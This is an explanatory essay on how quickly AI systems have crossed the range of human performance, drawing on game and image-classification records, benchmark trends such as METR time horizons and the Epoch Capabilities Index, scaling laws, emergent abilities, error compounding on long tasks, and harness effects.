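AI took about half a century to go from playing chess like a beginner to playing it better than anyone. In naming what is in a photograph, it went from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's in only three years. Most of the well-documented crossings of the human range took decades, longer than we would expect from Yudkowsky's scale, which puts the village idiot almost beside Einstein. Crossings since 2023 look much faster, but few of them have human scores for both the bottom and the top of the range.

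### Games, photographs and eye scans

AI Impacts collected most of its crossing times in 2020. For each task, its researchers chose a lower and an upper human level and looked up when a machine first reached each. The levels differ a good deal between tasks.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | A novice | The world champion | about 1956 to 1994 | about 38 |
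| Chess | A beginner, rated 800 | The highest human rating | 1957 to 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | A beginner, ranked 30 kyu | The top-ranked player | before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game | A strong professional | 1998 to 2018 | about 20 |
| Diabetic eye disease | Just below an eye specialist | Eye specialists | 1996 to 2016 | about 20 |
| Naming photographs | The median of five untrained people | The better of two trained people | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

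Chess has the best record because players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts a beginner at 800 and the best human rating at 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The first complete chess program, from about 1957, probably played at around 800, according to an unsourced graph. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. AI Impacts therefore ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902.

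These dates imply an average gain of 43 points a year inside the human range. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, a further gain of 47 points a year. Chess programs improved at about the same pace above the human level as below it. If returns had become steep near the top of the human range, ratings should have risen faster there, unless developers had also reduced their effort.

The dates for the other board games are rougher. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the 1980s, because early Go programs rarely entered tournaments. The end date is firmer, since AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. For draughts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers the period from 1956, when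 Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw. Most of the draughts data come from Wikipedia, where AI Impacts found several discrepancies.

StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates beginner-level play by AI to the game's release in 1998, based on accounts from people who write StarCraft programs. It dates the end of AI's crossing of the human range to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's standings. But AlphaStar was playing StarCraft II, a later game, so the twenty years between these dates don't measure progress on a single task.

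AlphaStar hadn't passed the best players either. In 2019 it ranked within the top 0.15 per cent of 90,000 European players (Scientific American, *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*), so more than a hundred people could still have been ahead of it. Many observers thought it won by controlling its armies faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers that mostly correct. If so, AlphaStar crossed the human range in control before it did so in strategy.

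AI crossed the human range quickly in image classification, but that range covers much less variation in skill than the range in chess. The ImageNet test asks contestants to label photographs, with five guesses for each. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020), five untrained people scored between 74 and 89 per cent, with a median of 81. The better of two trained annotators scored 94.9 per cent. The program AlexNet scored 84.7 per cent in 2012, and a successor reached 95.5 per cent in 2015. Before 2012, researchers had needed at least 14 years to bring image classifiers up to the untrained level. The trained annotators had practised on only a few hundred images, whereas a chess champion has practised since childhood. Nobody competes seriously at labelling photographs, so the best possible human score may be higher.

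AI progressed slowly across a very narrow range of performance in detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A test's sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy eyes it correctly clears. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts the average eye specialist at 82 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88 per cent sensitivity and 84 per cent specificity, so it missed fewer cases than specialists did but raised about three times as many false alarms. In 2016 a Google program reached 97.5 and 93.4 per cent, roughly level with specialists overall. Johnson says this took "around ten years", but her dates are twenty years apart.

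Even that crossing may not hold outside the laboratory. The trade magazine Retinal Physician describes a later comparison of seven programs on images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent, and most did no better than human graders.

### How the unit affects the width

How wide the human range looks depends on the measure. In chess it looks enormous, because a gap of 2,000 Elo points gives the stronger player predicted odds of 100,000 to one. Percentages can make a range look narrow even when the error rate changes a lot. When accuracy on ImageNet rises from 81 to 94.9 per cent, the error rate falls almost fourfold, from 19 to 5.1 per cent.

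AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* favours the view that the human range is wide, and supports it with several other measures. Go ranks run from 30 kyu through several levels of amateur and professional dan. Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often published at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100.

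AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large compared with the space below it, but warns that most of its cases are board games. Games are weak evidence for this conclusion because they leave out most of the space below the human range. The chess scale begins roughly where a program can play a legal game, which no mouse or chimpanzee can do. AI taking a long time to cross the human range in chess therefore doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's scale, which starts with a mouse.

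Chess ratings also reflect years of practice. A reader of Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, compared this practice to further training that improves an AI model on only one subject, and asked how fast AI crosses the human range without special training for the task. Today's language models are closer to that case than chess programs are, because one model attempts thousands of kinds of task, although developers still train them especially hard on mathematics and programming.

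### Recent progress in mathematics and software

The fastest recent rise is on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch corrected the benchmark in between and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The revision dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and a wrong answer key can lower a model's score even when its solution is correct.

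People's scores on Tier 4 are unknown. The nearest comparison is a contest that Epoch held in 2025 with mostly easier FrontierMath problems. Teams of four or five people with strong mathematical backgrounds had four and a half hours and solved 19 per cent of the problems on average. Together, the teams solved about 35 per cent. OpenAI's small model o4-mini solved 22 per cent, so AI had already overtaken the average team. The rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent may therefore have happened mostly above the level that a team of able people can reach in an afternoon, but no one has measured what specialists could do with several weeks for each problem.

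A percentage score can also make steady progress look like a leap. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers model the chance that an AI of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b as

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that every problem on a test has the same difficulty, that a is 1, and that a model starts with a score of 5 per cent. If its ability then rises in equal steps of one unit, it scores 13, 28, 51, 74, 89 and 96 per cent. The third and fourth steps each add 23 points and the last adds 7, although ability rose by the same amount each time. The more alike a test's problems are in difficulty, the more sudden the rise looks.

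The research organisation METR uses a measure that has no ceiling in principle. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimate the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 12 hours, roughly two hundred times that of GPT-4 three years earlier. METR calculates that the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

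The newest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that interval is about sixteen times the bottom. That is four doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above that length are unreliable because the task set has too few long tasks.

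Time horizons don't show where a model stands in the human range either. They measure a task by how long it takes people, and people have no fixed task length at which they start to fail. A mediocre programmer and an excellent one can both work on a project for months, but they differ in speed and quality. Rising horizons show that models can do longer pieces of skilled work, but no particular horizon marks the point where they pass the best people.

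### Epoch's index and the change in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

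Epoch found that progress had also sped up on two other measures, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. Across the three measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

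Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests developers haven't trained models for such conditions. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and training by trial and error works best.

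The change of pace thus coincided with a new training method and was strongest where that method works best. If the capability landscape were steep near human level, models should improve faster as they approach that level, whatever method developers use. The timing better fits an irregular landscape, in which a discovery opens a stretch of easy progress. The pattern also resembles Grace's finding that jumps in technology tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

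A result from November 2026 may be the start of another change, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call it "just one data point". They report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above Astra's previous record and higher than the earlier trend predicted. A line that rises 14 points a year from GPT-5 reaches about 168 at that date. The score is six points above that line, which is more than the usual uncertainty of about three points in either direction, but Epoch's figures also shift. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had given Astra 166, three points less than its score in November.

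The index ranks models against one another and has no score for people, so it can't show when AI entered or left the human range.

### What calendar time leaves out

Developers used more computing, money and staff every year during all these crossings. The time a crossing takes depends on how fast they added resources as well as on how much each addition achieved:

years to cross = width of the range / (gain per tenfold increase in compute × tenfold increases per year)

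Suppose two fields each cross a range of 100 points in ten years. In the first, budgets stay level and computers double in speed every two years, so compute grows 32-fold and each tenfold increase brings 66 points. In the second, computers improve at the same rate but budgets also grow tenfold every two years, so each tenfold increase in compute brings only 15 points. Returns to compute are more than four times as high in the first field, even though both crossings take ten years. Heavy spending can therefore produce a fast crossing despite poor returns, and a field with good returns can still cross slowly if few people pursue them.

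There is enough data on chess to express its crossing of the human range in terms of compute. Grace reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, or 100 to 200 points from a tenfold increase. Hardware alone would have needed between 10 and 21 tenfold increases to produce the 2,100-point gain from beginner level to Rybka. If hardware doubled every two years from 1957 to 2006, there were only about seven tenfold increases, enough for between a third and 70 per cent of the gain. Better programming must have accounted for most of the rest.

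In these units, returns to compute in chess are modest. Ten times the hardware gains a program 100 to 200 points, so it should take between 64 and 76 per cent of the points in a match against the same program on the original hardware. Its odds improve by a factor of two or three at most.

Grace estimated very roughly that doubling a brain's size would add about 300 Elo points, at least five times what a chess program gains from a doubling. At that rate, seven doublings would cover the whole human range. Her calculation assumes a correlation of one third between brain size and intelligence. Later studies found a weaker correlation, which reduces the gain to around 200 points. The estimate also extrapolates from differences among people, so it is only weak evidence that AI built on better principles could cross the range with fewer doublings than chess programs needed.

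DeepMind's AlphaZero crossed the human range in chess within hours, starting from random moves and learning only by playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doesn't count this as a fast crossing because the first weak chess programs appeared decades earlier, but it allows that such a leap could be more relevant to forecasts about AI that transforms the world. People took decades to find a good method and build hardware for it, after which training took only hours. Even that fast training doesn't prove steep returns to compute, because the total compute used grows more than ten-thousandfold between the first second of a training run and the end of its fourth hour.

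Recent AI progress sped up while growth in the supply of computing slowed. Bogaart and her colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over roughly the same period, the index's annual gain rose from 8 points to 15. This suggests that new methods, rather than growth in the number of chips, were the main cause of the faster pace. The comparison is crude, because world capacity differs from the training compute of any one model, and laboratories may have been using chips from earlier years or giving more of their chips to research.

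### Uneven skills

An AI can cross the human range quickly in each skill and still take decades to cross it on average across skills. Suppose a job consists of ten skills, and an AI takes two years to go from the weakest human level to the best in each. If it enters the human range in one new skill every two years, its average takes twenty years to cross the range. Grace used a similar argument in 2015 to suggest that general AI would cross the human range slowly, because it would combine many abilities that arrive at different times.

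Machines' performance relative to people varies between tasks partly because some tasks suit human brains better than others. The blog Second Thoughts compares multiplication, where computers are vastly better than people, with chess, where their lead is much smaller. Nobody is good at checking thousands of possible continuations in a chess game, but chess also depends on judging patterns, and some people do that well. The tasks on which Grace found that AI crossed the human range quickly, such as arithmetic and narrow perception tasks, were also the easiest or narrowest ones.

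Recent models show this unevenness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing, its new model took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that software can check. Mathematicians had begun a project in 2024, with five years of funding, to do only part of that job, though the model may have built on their work. But in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had given six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they couldn't yet replace its staff.

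The time taken varies just as much between games. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of their attempts at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a complex board game at which models learned poorly from their earlier attempts.

A skill can also lag for decades and then improve suddenly. AI Impacts once placed robots in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range for some physical tasks, and cited an estimate that twenty years of research had brought robotic grasping less than 1 per cent of the way to human level. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier, had scored 27.6 per cent.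 These scores come from a simulation, and without a human score for comparison they don't show how much of the human range the new model crossed.

Models are less uneven in other respects than these examples suggest. One of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that benchmark scores are well correlated even across fields, so a model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming too. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a gap worth only about five months of progress on the main index. But a correlation between models doesn't show that they are equally far along the human range in every field. All of them could be far better than people at mathematics and far worse at managing a project, even if their scores in the two rose together.

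In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the management professor Ethan Mollick says the newest models are "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. One model read the code of two apps and turned a small keyboard into a games console at the first attempt, but he finds it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors.

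Uneven skills slow the rise of the average, but they can make the automation of whole jobs more sudden. If a job needs all ten skills in the example, an AI that has only nine can't do it alone, however much better than people it is at those nine. Once it gains the tenth, it can do the entire job and is already far better than people at most of it. An employer who waited for complete automation would see no benefit for nearly twenty years and then a very large one. If people supplied the missing skills, as Ngo suggests, the benefit would come earlier and more gradually.

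## Experiments on size, training and long tasks in AI models

Developers usually change a model's size, design, data and training together, so the record of AI progress can't show how much each contributed. Researchers can separate these effects by training models that differ in only one respect, which they can't do with apes. In these experiments, increasing a model's size reduces its prediction error smoothly, with diminishing returns. The same gains can look steep when measured by the length of task a model completes.

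### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a vast amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent.

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers add resources. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

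L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor, because text is partly unpredictable however good the model is. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a language model improves with a fourfold increase in size, like the one from chimpanzee to human brains. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. For a model a quarter of the size trained on the same text, it gives 1.99. Quadrupling the size therefore raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token from about 13.7 to 14.4 per cent. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants in the formula, but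 their version gives almost the same gain.

If developers split extra compute optimally between model size and training text, each tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of the error above the floor. Halving that error takes about 90 times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that each halving of the error takes a million times the compute. His figure matches an earlier formula, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which has no floor and so counts the whole loss as error. Both formulas describe a gently falling curve, and the difference in what they count as error explains the ten-thousandfold gap in the compute needed to halve it.

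### The dispute over emergent abilities

A small fall in loss might still bring a large gain in what a model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. They called abilities that appeared only in larger models emergent. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples.

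Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness could come from the scoring. For example, a sum with a ten-digit answer might earn a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability r, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability r^10. As r rises through 50, 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent, the score goes from 0.1 to 11, 35, 60 and 90 per cent. A researcher who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly. According to the summary of the reply in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the same models improved smoothly and predictably on smoother measures. But *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that changing the measure removed the jump for only some of the abilities.

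Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abrupt gains even in the probability of the correct token, a measure with no pass mark. The researchers traced abilities to attention heads, the parts of a model that pick out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. When they directly altered a handful of these heads, an ability appeared earlier than it would have through training. So a model can lack a whole ability because one small part is missing. The models' average loss still fell smoothly, because sudden gains in many separate skills average out.

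Luck also affects what a model learns, because training starts from random numbers, and a different random start, or seed, can lead to a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained models of the same size from many seeds. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, and larger models had a gradually better chance of landing in the successful group. Someone who trained only one model of each size could mistake this gradual improvement for a sudden breakthrough. The experiments were small and used tasks such as grammar and handling inputs longer than those in training. The finding may still apply to evolution, which produced only one human line and one chimpanzee line. Two lineages with similar brains could differ in an ability partly because one was lucky.

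Researchers disagree about how well they can predict such gains. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law relates benchmark accuracy to training compute. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found a close fit to a straight-line law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely, which may explain why a team using one fixed procedure found a more consistent pattern than a survey of many teams' results.

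Part of the difficulty is that averaging the loss discards information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a forecasting program that uses the losses on individual tokens instead. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by about 2 percentage points on average, an error 44 per cent smaller than the usual method's. But the program had data from the early part of each training run, which made the task easier than predicting the accuracy of a model that nobody has begun to train. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successful advance warnings of abilities in small models, where researchers knew which internal structure comes before the ability. They don't know the corresponding structure for most of the abilities that worry people.

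A jump in one skill is weak evidence that general ability rises steeply. It seems more likely to reflect uneven progress across skills. A jump can still be dangerous if the skill is dangerous, such as breaking into computers.

### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Long tasks give diminishing returns a way to become steep. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. The number of steps that it completes half the time is therefore

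ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | none |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

The last row improves on the one above it by only 0.09 percentage points, which would be too small to detect on most benchmarks, but it makes the task ten times as long. Halving the error rate always roughly doubles the length, so returns are proportionate to the reduction in errors. They are steep only when measured in percentage points of accuracy, and then only near 100 per cent. Going from 50 to 60 per cent adds about a third of a step.

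Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this idea with a task so simple that models hardly ever fail a single step. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion, and made the models answer without writing out any working.

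All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, the largest Qwen3, had made at least one mistake in over half of its attempts. Larger models kept going for considerably longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though the researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Combining several answers from a smaller model did not produce the same gains as using a larger one.

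The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays constant, but accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes these answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A model trained to continue a text with the most likely next words may continue a text full of errors with another error. The largest models tested, with over 200 billion parameters, did well when a long record of earlier answers was correct, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate.

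Models can also correct their mistakes, which the formula rules out. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, it would be as reliable as one with 99.9 per cent accuracy and could complete tasks ten times as long.

Long tasks alone don't make returns to compute steep. If step errors fell with compute as slowly as the loss above the floor does, a tenfold longer task would take about three million times the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If errors fell that slowly, this growth would lengthen tasks by about 24 per cent a year, whereas METR's time horizons have more than tripled each year since 2019. The comparison is crude, because the loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of mistakes in a programming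 task. But the gap is so wide that either errors on useful tasks fall much faster than the loss, or most of the gain came from something other than compute.

### Testing the constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to METR's tasks. He proposed that an AI agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Such an agent has a half-life, so if it completes a one-day task half the time, it completes a two-day task a quarter of the time.

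This implies that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Every model's 50 per cent horizon should then be 3.1 times its 80 per cent horizon, which can be checked against METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which he considered close enough given the noise.

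Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons on METR's original set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 10.7. With a constant hazard, an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50 per cent horizon of only 84 minutes. The longer figure is uncertain, but it would have to be more than three times too high for that prediction to be correct.

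In February 2026 Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had persuaded him by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success at length t is exp(−(t/s)^k). The number s sets the typical length, and the hazard is constant if k is 1 and declines during the task if k is smaller. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 predicts that the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon, which still doesn't account for the ratio for Opus 4.5. Ord had expected that model's k to be closer to the human value and was puzzled when it wasn't.

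A declining hazard would mean that an agent which survives the start of a task is increasingly likely to finish it. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve, as Ord warned in 2025. In an invented example, 40 per cent of tasks have a half-life of 25 minutes and the rest have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task, yet the agent's 80 per cent horizon is 23 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon is about 4 hours 24 minutes, close to the figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are from the easy group.

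Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no such curve, however precisely METR measures it, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Zhao shows that analysts can test for one by comparing how often two attempts at a task both succeed with how often one attempt succeeds at a similar task twice as long. The two rates are equal if the hazard is constant, but the longer task has the lower rate if the hazard rises as a task goes on.

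Zhao found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any of the models. For all five of the leading models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time. That length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the usual horizon, whereas constant hazards would make it four times shorter. But in METR's newer data, the evidence of a rising hazard disappears if Zhao uses only tasks that people were actually timed on. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If they are harder, the hazard may seem to rise when it doesn't.

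The formula p^n therefore helps explain why reliability matters, but it predicts any particular model's record poorly. Forecasts are especially uncertain for work that requires very high reliability. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, its 99 per cent horizon is about ten minutes with a constant hazard and under 40 seconds with a k of 0.6. An employer who needs 99 per cent reliability could wait years after the first news reports before the model was of much use.

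Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. As a model's horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability would have seemed to bring steep returns because of how hard METR's tasks happened to be.

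### How much better algorithms contributed

By one estimate, developers in 2023 needed 1/22,000 of the training compute they would have needed in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible for the reduction. They used ablation, removing one improvement from a modern model and measuring how much extra compute it then took to reach the same loss.

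In the experiments, most of the improvements each raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together raised it by less than a factor of ten, little more than a third of the product of the separate gains. Improvements overlap, so two changes that each double efficiency alone may not quadruple it together.

The biggest invention, the Transformer, differed in that its advantage grew with scale. It replaced the LSTM, a design used in many language models before 2017, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The Transformer uses attention heads to look back directly at any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolating, they estimated the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for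 the largest training runs of 2017.

The switch to the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training text account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gain that could be reconstructed, measured in multiples. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The growth of the advantage within the tested range is much better supported.

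If an algorithm helps more on larger hardware, there is no fixed split between the gains from size and the gains from design. A developer who invented the Transformer in 2012 but had only a small computer would have gained little from it. The same applies to the old disagreement about whether people outdo chimpanzees because of bigger brains or better inherited algorithms, since a change in the brain's design could have been nearly useless in an ape-sized brain and valuable in one four times as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if algorithms work this way, a sudden leap in their quality won't bring unlimited gains until developers have the compute to exploit it.

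### Reasoning training and harnesses

Developers can also improve a model without making it bigger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters. Sinha and colleagues tested both models on a version of the running-total task where the model receives all the words at once. V3 couldn't reliably handle even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1 managed more than 100.

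Some of this gain comes from writing out the working, not from the training. Ordinary models also did much better when Sinha and colleagues told them to reason step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar example, in which models got much better at adding large numbers when prompted to go step by step, with no change to the models themselves. But Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were also no longer thrown off by mistakes in the record, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training and a different way of working had fixed a fault that making models larger had not. Part of the reason may simply be that these models don't have access to their own earlier reasoning, so they start each turn afresh.

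Leading reasoning models still differed widely in how many numbers they could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If each model's error rate were constant and its errors independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 per cent per step. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step would then produce the eighteenfold difference in length between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are all from 2025, and the task has little in common with real work, where there are many possible actions and often several good plans.

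The harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts, can matter as much as training. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported scores for the same model with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

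| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best run in the second harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run in the first. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens in the second.

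Astra evidently had most of the ability it needed but repeatedly lost track of its reasoning. The harness removed that bottleneck, a gain that can come only once, and a score of 99.9 per cent leaves almost no room for another. The fair comparison between models uses the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, but smaller than the one many people cite when they compare Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent.

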